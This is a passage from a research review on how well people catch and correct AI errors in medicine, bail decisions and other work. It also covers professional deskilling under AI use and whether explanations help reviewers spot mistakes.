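If these rates had held across all of the last 40 mammograms, where the suggestions contained 12 errors, the most experienced radiologists would have corrected about 5.5 errors and introduced about 5, ending with roughly 11.5. The least experienced would have ended with about 15. The most experienced group would therefore have barely improved on an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and at the same rates they would have worsened the ratings of an AI with an error rate below 28%. This estimate is rough because radiologists can reasonably disagree by one step on such a scale, and they might overrule a better AI less often.

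Training in how to use AI doesn't solve the problem. In the trial with planted errors mentioned earlier, flawed advice lowered physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores by nearly 12 points, even though all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the chatbot was optional and that about 70% did so, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average suggests. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether good advice helped as much as bad advice hurt.

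A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to make physicians more careful. In it, 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, with serious errors planted in three of its answers. Half of them saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal for each answer based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than physicians who saw only the answers. Part of the improvement came from the other models' ratings, which showed the physicians which answers to check. The ratings are still useful to a hospital, because physicians who can't review everything thoroughly could concentrate on the answers rated poorly.

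In all these trials, errors were far more common than they would be with a good system, so participants had more reason to stay alert than most reviewers would have.

### The Kenyan trial with real patients

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited is a large exception. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave an AI assistant to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, read what the officers entered in the patient's record and warned them when something looked wrong, but the officers made the final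 decisions.

Experts later rated the records of officers who had the assistant more highly, and judged their diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. Patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the assistant, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the results slightly favoured the assistant, but were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

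This rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* reports that in an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same chain of clinics, the assistant reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. If it had also cut treatment failures by 16%, the rate would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.7%, too small a change for a trial of this size to detect reliably. Most primary care patients recover even if the doctor makes a mistake, so better decisions are hard to detect in outcomes.

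Experts in the trial also examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had raised its most serious alert. They considered its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if that includes all 232 cases in which the clinicians ignored the advice, they followed at least some of it in the other 484. Because the advice was usually good, their most common mistake was probably to adopt only part of it.

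People followed bad advice too readily in the trials with planted errors, whereas officers in Kenya seem to have made too little use of good advice. Some officers may have had unrecorded reasons for not following it, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. Because no clinic let the AI decide alone, the trial can't show whether that would have been better for patients.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

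Bail decisions provide more evidence from real cases, because many American judges see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. But researchers can check a prediction only if the judge released the defendant, since someone in jail cannot miss a court date.

It is hard to compare a judge with an algorithm because no one can observe how the defendants the judge jailed would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them get into trouble, a rate of 20%. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the same people, 12 of whom got into trouble. The other ten are people the judge jailed. The algorithm's rate could be anywhere from 15%, if all ten would have stayed out of trouble, to 27.5%, if none would have, so it could be clearly better or clearly worse than the judge.

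Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this using 37,855 cases and 62 judges from a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, those defendants' later behavior shows what would happen if the algorithm released them all. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. Without this workaround, the same data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

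The study also compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a judge who simply prefers to release more people doesn't count as a worse predictor.

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended jail. These overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, so it seems unlikely that the judges were just pursuing a different goal.

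*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 early cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score before choosing to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it.

Randomisation lets researchers compare the judge's total errors with and without the score, even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the same unknown number, *N*, in each would behave if released without bail. With the score, the judge releases 60 of those people, and without it 58. The judge has required bail unnecessarily from *N* − 60 people in one group and *N* − 58 in the other, a difference of two whatever *N* is. Researchers can directly count the other errors, which are the released defendants who misbehaved.

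The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge's decisions differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen them and 25% when the judge had. Following the recommendations without review would also have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because many more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. But if one considers a violent crime more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, the data don't clearly show whether the judge or the score did better.

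The algorithm beat most judges in one city and lost to a judge in another, but the two studies measured different things. Among the Wisconsin defendants whose scores the judge didn't see, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36.5%, while the judge required it from 25.2%. The Wisconsin study counts that severity against the algorithm, but Angelova and colleagues remove its effect by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm could rank defendants well by risk and still have a badly chosen cut-off. If so, a court would do better to change the cut-off than to have a judge correct its effects case by case.

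Seeing a score can also change decisions for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges became 30% to 40% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. This fits the idea that judges risk less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it. Overall, though, research has found that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

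### Which results apply to the AI of late 2026

The findings about how well the machines perform are mostly out of date. GPT-4's scores are weak evidence about current models, and so is the average in the 2024 analysis, which includes many experiments where people were better than the AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model would have made worse bail decisions than the judge, but the model dated from 2024 or earlier. A newer randomised trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (2026), should allow a better comparison, because the researchers could see all the information the judges had.

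Findings about people are likely to last longer. Better software hasn't made radiologists better at noticing its wrong suggestions, and judges still react to the same irrelevant details. The 2026 update supports this, since generative AI produced much the same pattern as older systems. But the numbers may not apply to newer models, because their errors may be harder to spot. The most recent model in any of these trials, ChatGPT-5.1, is already well behind the best available.

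As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the machine was better alone and people made its results worse. The damage could shrink if people learn to defer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis. In three studies with detailed data, participants moved towards the better AI's answers over time if they had useful signals to learn from. A reviewer who almost always defers does little harm, but still has to be paid and catches few errors.

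### What makes an override useful

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were about as experienced as the rest and overrode it about as often, for similar defendants. They differed from the other judges in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges benefit from information the algorithm lacks by building a model of each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. If a judge does better than a model that imitates them, they must be making good use of other facts. The good judges did better than their model, but the others did worse, so for them the extra information only made decisions less consistent. In a survey, the good judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight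 to an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk.

A hospital could use the same test on its reviewers. If a reviewer does well, the hospital could find out what they are noticing and, if possible, give that information to the AI. Each time this works, reviewers have less to add. Language models can already read free-text notes that a bail score doesn't use, so reviewers' remaining advantage is probably in what nobody has written down, such as how ill a patient looks.

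People also need to find out whether their overrides were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Berger and colleagues re-examined included conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case, and the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it, slightly worse. The evidence for this difference is tentative, and no study assigned feedback at random, but it suggests that the poor average results may understate how well people can do.

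Real work often gives misleading feedback. A judge may hear that a released defendant has been arrested again but can't learn that a jailed defendant would have behaved, so the only mistakes judges can see are lenient ones. The weaker judges overreacted to such news. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

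The importance of time is harder to establish because none of these studies randomly varied how long people had. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Kenyan officers had a median of 11 minutes for a whole consultation. People in such a hurry probably could not often work out why they disagreed with a machine, but the best judges still improved somewhat on its decisions under the same conditions as the others.

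Reviewers need to know their own weak spots because overriding the machine assumes that they are right and it is wrong. A radiologist who is good at identifying small bleeds but poor at identifying old ones should overrule the software on small bleeds and defer to it on old ones. To do that, they need separate results for each kind of case, not just a general sense of being a good radiologist.

Courts can't easily solve the problem by letting only the best judges override. The judges in the bail study averaged about 610 cases and perhaps 110 overrides each, generally too few to tell reliably which judges were good at overriding. Hospitals can test this more easily, because they can give a radiologist several hundred old scans with known diagnoses, along with the AI's right and wrong readings. They can then count how often the radiologist fixes an error or changes a correct reading to a wrong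 one, and for which kinds of scan.

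## Evidence on how professional skills fade or grow under AI use

A test on old scans shows how well radiologists can correct an AI today, but the result could be out of date in a few years because working with AI changes how much practice they get and how closely they look. Most of the direct evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, where clinics routinely record what each doctor finds and can easily switch the AI off.

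In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything in the video that resembles one. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

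### Falling detection at four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics were in a trial that used the software only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared the unaided examinations from about three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

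Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of six percentage points, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If it reflects worse performance, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors found no adenoma where they would previously have found one.

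The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the kind closest to becoming cancer, per 100 examinations in both periods. They found six cancers in total before and eight after. So they probably missed mainly small adenomas, although there were too few advanced adenomas and cancers to rule out a change in how often doctors found them.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. When the same doctors used the software in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done earlier without it. In randomised trials, such software raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so the doctors should have reached roughly 36% with AI if nothing else had changed. Detection therefore seems to have fallen whether the software was on or off. Lost skill could explain this, because the software can only mark what the doctor brings into view, but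 so could a change in the patients or in working conditions.

The mix of patients and the doctors' workload probably both changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and it doesn't give the reason for the examination in over a third of cases. However, the second period included more men, who have more adenomas, and this would tend to raise the detection rate.

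Some of the fall may also have been a return to normal after an unusually good few months. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. There is no obvious reason why AI should have harmed the women's skills so much more. A clinic without AI over the same winter would have helped to test this explanation, but all four clinics introduced it within a few weeks of each other.

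Lack of practice is an especially weak explanation because the doctors had 28 years' experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations in the second period without AI. If the software did cause the fall, it more likely changed how they paid attention. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

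In the study's second period, detection was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, but both rates were lower than in the first period. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that alternate between the two will overstate how much AI helps.

### Studies from Japan and Norway

A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a hospital that installed detection software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal".

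The improvement may have come from the doctors' three years of added experience rather than from AI, and that experience could have hidden a small loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the hospital did not assign patients to the rooms at random, though the researchers matched patients with similar characteristics.

A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. That is possible, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the patients in the rooms without AI may have been sicker. Either way, the finding concerns how well doctors work with AI rather than their skill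 without it.

The Norwegian study comes closest to testing whether a loss lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, neither group's unaided detection had clearly changed.

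For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with any change between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. That range excludes a relative fall as large as the one in Poland, but not a smaller one that would matter to patients. The less experienced group's results are weaker evidence because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the group had been gaining experience throughout.

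Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile their results with the Polish ones. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having the software and recover once it is gone. This fits a lapse in attention better than a lost skill. However, the Norwegian study didn't test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so their unaided performance may never have declined. The Japanese doctors also had AI in only some rooms, yet their unaided detection held up.

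These studies give little reason to think experienced colonoscopists quickly lose their skill. They are weaker evidence about other medical work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of clinical reasoning and AI, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A colonoscopist who uses detection software also still steers the camera and examines the bowel, whereas a physician who accepts an AI's diagnosis may skip most of the reasoning.

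### What airline pilots kept and lost

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer, and it has taken over some of their thinking as well as their handling of the controls. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) switched off different automatic systems in a Boeing 747 simulator and graded how well 16 airline pilots managed without them.

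The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows pilots what control movements to make) turned off. Without either, the pilots still stayed on course almost all the time, though they strayed from their assigned speed or altitude somewhat more often.

The pilots did worse at navigation. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, they could still tune the older radio equipment and fly to a beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

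The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made the instruments give false readings. The pilots nearly always said aloud that something was wrong, but often did not work out what. When an altimeter failed, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots let the plane slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to keep people as checkers, because the pilots could not always deal with the errors they noticed.

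Each pilot took the test only once, so the study couldn't measure how much skill they had lost. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 study that tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same pattern. The pilots kept their skill with the controls but became significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing the plane's position and recognising abnormal situations.

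Attention seems to matter too. The researchers regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more frequent mind-wandering made more navigation errors and took longer to recover from the false airspeed readings. Pilots who stop following what the automation is doing may lose the ability to do it themselves, or weaker pilots may simply daydream more.

If medicine follows the same pattern as aviation, surgeons who let software plan each operation could keep their manual skill but become worse at planning. A hospital that assessed only their technique would miss the change. Nearly all of a judge's work is mental, and pilots found mental skills the hardest to keep up.

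### Losing a skill or making less effort

People may perform poorly without AI because they can no longer do the task or because they don't try as hard, and these causes are easy to confuse. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, show how quickly performance can drop. In one experiment, adults recruited online answered reading comprehension questions, half with help from GPT-5. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone the same three questions. Those who had used AI answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

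Giving up explains only part of the gap. If the AI group had attempted the extra questions it skipped, and done as well on them as the other group, the 13-point gap would have shrunk by about six points. The rest came from wrong answers, some of which may also have been due to carelessness. The session lasted about 13 minutes, which is too short for anyone's reading skills to fade. The participants also had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

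A larger experiment with fractions found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. How people used the AI seemed to matter more. Participants who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. These groups had scored about the same on an initial test, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may just have been more determined.

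A hospital needs to know whether its doctors have lost skill or become less careful, because the remedies differ. Lost skill takes practice to rebuild, possibly a lot of it, before doctors can work safely alone. Those who have only become less careful may recover as soon as they know that the AI is off and that a patient depends on them. The hospital could switch the software off for several weeks, with warning, and track whether results recover quickly, which would suggest reduced effort, or slowly, which would suggest lost skill. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so their experiments can't show whether the lapse was brief or lasting.

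### Learning a skill with AI available

Never-skilling is easier to study than deskilling, because researchers can teach people something new and test them the same day. In the trial mentioned earlier, from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers used a code library that was new to all of them, and those with an AI assistant did worse on a quiz than those without one. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

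The programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this is why that group learned more, and the AI group's particular weakness at debugging fits this explanation. Shen and Tamkin also used screen recordings to sort the AI group by how each programmer had used AI.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
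| Asked a few questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers who worked to understand the code did about as well on the quiz as those who had no AI (67%). Those who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have differed in ability or interest.

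Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this problem by assigning nearly a thousand high school students to practise maths with one of two chatbots or without AI. Students given an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 got practice grades 48% higher than those of classmates without AI, but their grades were 17% lower when they later worked alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, these students had relied on the chatbot to solve the problems and hadn't learned the concepts well enough.

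The second chatbot used the same model, but added guidance from teachers and instructions designed to protect learning. It raised practice grades by 127% and largely prevented the later harm, but it did not improve unaided work nearly as much. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were a great success. A hospital could make the same mistake if it judged residents by the work they do with AI.

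The evidence on trainee doctors is limited, but some of it is positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study covered only six doctors, so individual differences between them could explain the result.

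### When people learn from a better machine

Some people become better at their work after using AI. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer support workers, found that an AI assistant that suggested replies helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best workers became slightly faster but their quality declined slightly.

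Outages of the AI assistant gave researchers a natural test of what customer support workers had learned. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that, during these outages, workers who had been using the assistant still outperformed those who never had. The assistant was trained on successful conversations, so it could pass on good answers that new workers didn't yet know. Remembering good answers helps in customer support, but it would help a doctor less with an unusual combination of symptoms.

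In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and programs stronger than any person later became widely available. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used such a program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more likely to be good.

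Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game and that younger players gained more than older ones. Players can memorise openings, so some of the improvement may be copying rather than better judgement. Neither study could randomly give some professionals access to AI, but the timing makes it hard to attribute most of the change to anything else.

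Go has several advantages for learning. Players must choose every move themselves in a tournament, so AI doesn't take away their practice. Afterwards they can use a program to see where they went wrong, how much each mistake hurt their position, and how the game might have continued. Most medical work provides no such review. A radiologist who has already seen the software's mark can't know whether they would have found a bleed alone, and may never hear what happened to the patient.

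Feedback alone may not be enough to improve skills. The Norwegian trainees saw the software mark polyps in real time but showed no clear lasting improvement. A doctor can learn from a mark on the screen that they nearly missed something, but not how to search better. Programmers who had the assistant fix their errors also got immediate answers, and they had the lowest scores of all.

It is less certain that people must attempt a task before seeing the answer. The two programmers with the highest scores had the AI write the code first, then asked questions until they understood it. Two people prove very little, but their approach resembles learning from a worked example. The more successful learners all still did some of the thinking. That seems to have been enough to avoid harm, as with the guided maths chatbot and the hints on fractions. The larger gains came where the machine's output also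 contained something the people did not know.

### Tests of ways to preserve skill

The obvious remedy is to schedule some work without AI. The Polish and Japanese clinics both did so, and unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so we can't tell whether the unaided sessions helped. If AI caused the fall in Poland, doing almost half of the work without it did not prevent the decline. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the content of the practice matters too, because pilots who fly by hand while following the computer's directions are practising the part they are least likely to forget.

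The experiments with learners and the experience of Go players somewhat support the earlier suggestion that professionals record their own answer before they see the AI's, but they don't show that this would preserve a doctor's skill over several years. Every first reading would also test unaided competence, so a hospital could spot a decline early. But people may try less hard when they know an AI will follow. Budzyń and colleagues cite some evidence for this, an experiment in which mammogram readers found significantly fewer cancers when they merely expected AI support. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing readers the results of their own first readings.

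Simulation is supported by better evidence, at least for some skills. Casner and colleagues cite a study in which people retained complex medical procedures for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator, and other evidence that computer-based simulators could help pilots keep up their thinking skills. But in their own test, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest when the instruments failed. They suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but don't learn how to diagnose a new one. A hospital that used the same ten simulated emergencies every year could expect a similar result.

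Casner and colleagues also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, by working out for themselves what it should do next. They did not test this, and they doubt whether people can stay focused for long on a system that rarely fails.

Randomised trials could compare these remedies. One group of clinics might use AI for every patient, another might work without it one day a week, and a third might have doctors read each case themselves before seeing the AI's result. After a year or two, doctors from all three groups would read the same difficult cases without AI. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised trials broadly like this. To separate skill from effort, the researchers could test the doctors again after a few weeks of ordinary work without AI.

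## Evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors

A doctor who has stayed skilled at reading scans can still miss an AI's mistake if nothing about the output looks wrong. Developers add explanations partly to make mistakes easier to see. This works only if the explanation looks different when the output is wrong and the reader knows enough to notice.

Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. Its explanations contain an odd feature, such as a heatmap centred outside the organ being examined, in 60% of the wrong cases and 2% of the right ones. A reader who spots every odd feature will question 300 errors and 190 correct outputs, which is a good use of time. If the odd feature also appeared in 30% of the right cases, the reader would have to question 2,850 correct outputs to find the same 300 errors. A reader who recognised only one odd feature in four would find 75 errors.

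A person who spots an AI's error still has to find the right answer. If the AI is right in 95% of cases and a doctor detects all of its errors, a doctor who then gets 80% of the remaining cases right brings the final accuracy to 99%. A doctor whose unaided accuracy on those cases has fallen to 50% brings it to only 97.5%, which leaves two and a half times as many errors. Explanations therefore can't replace the competence needed to correct errors, though that competence is of little use when an error leaves no visible trace.

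### Heatmaps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians had to work out what was causing patients' respiratory failure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to rate anyone aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia.

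About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. With the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

The clinicians were right about 73% of the time when working alone. The changes from that baseline come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, except the figure for the biased model with heatmaps, which comes from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

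| Model | Accuracy without heatmaps (231 clinicians) | Accuracy with heatmaps (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Deliberately biased | 61.7% | about 64% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points. If clinicians had recognised the faulty heatmaps and ignored those predictions, their accuracy would have stayed near 73%. Each group saw fewer than 700 biased predictions, so even the two-point gain could be due to chance.

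Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. A patch of colour over the spine suggests the model relied on the wrong part of the image, but it doesn't settle whether the patient has pneumonia, which is common at 85. The bias was also fairly crude, and a good product's remaining errors would probably be harder to see.

Heatmaps from models without a planted bias have added little either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well, but the last increase could easily be due to chance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence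 in diagnosing melanoma*, AI raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not improve accuracy further. Both studies measured average accuracy, so the explanations could have helped clinicians catch some of the AI's errors and lowered accuracy on other cases.

### Explanations that increase agreement

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to decide whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%, so the explanations didn't improve accuracy.

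The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people agreed with it more often in both cases. The explanations did not help them tell good advice from bad. The same happened with logic questions from a law school admission test, where a researcher had adapted the explanations from a textbook.

Explanations that persuade people to agree with an AI more often could improve their results if the AI outperforms them and they reject too much of its good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers seem to have done. But a hospital that only wants more agreement could get it more cheaply by letting the AI decide.

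Seeing how a model works can also make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,250 people estimate the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a simple pricing model. Some of these people saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. The people who saw the formula could have worked this out, but they corrected the estimate less than the people who didn't see it.

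The people who saw a short formula were best at predicting the model's estimates, so in that sense they understood it better. Their disadvantage may have come from having too much to look at. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a note pointing out which apartments were unusual, the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

The participants weren't property experts, so the results may not carry over to doctors or judges. But the results do weaken the argument that readable models help people catch errors while making a decision, as these participants had to. By contrast, researchers found faults in Caruana's readable pneumonia model by studying it at length before anyone used it.

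### Answers that are easy to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached that answer matters much less.

The clearest example is a maze. If an AI's answer is only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check requires following the route only once, while finding the route may take a long search.

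The same kind of explanation can be conclusive for one task and useless for another. When an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names the city of Ulm, that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

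Fok and Weld list 29 earlier tests of explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation made the AI's answer verifiable, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking but somewhat less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations made answers verifiable and presumably knew the results when they did.

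An explanation may also let people verify only one kind of answer. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but an invalid one doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a radiologist can quickly check a spot that scan-reading software has marked, but not a scan it has left unmarked. A judge can check that a precedent cited by an AI exists and supports the point, but can't confirm in the same way that no contrary precedent exists.

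Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Nothing in a defendant's file proves that they will return for trial, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation of a bail score might reveal that a clerk had entered someone else's convictions, but it can't show that the forecast is right.

Verification always requires some knowledge of the task. Fok and Weld adopt a condition from research on groups, which is that people who can't solve a problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. For a maze, that means knowing that walls block the way, and for a drug dose it might mean knowing which organ clears the drug.

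### Ways to make people think before they agree

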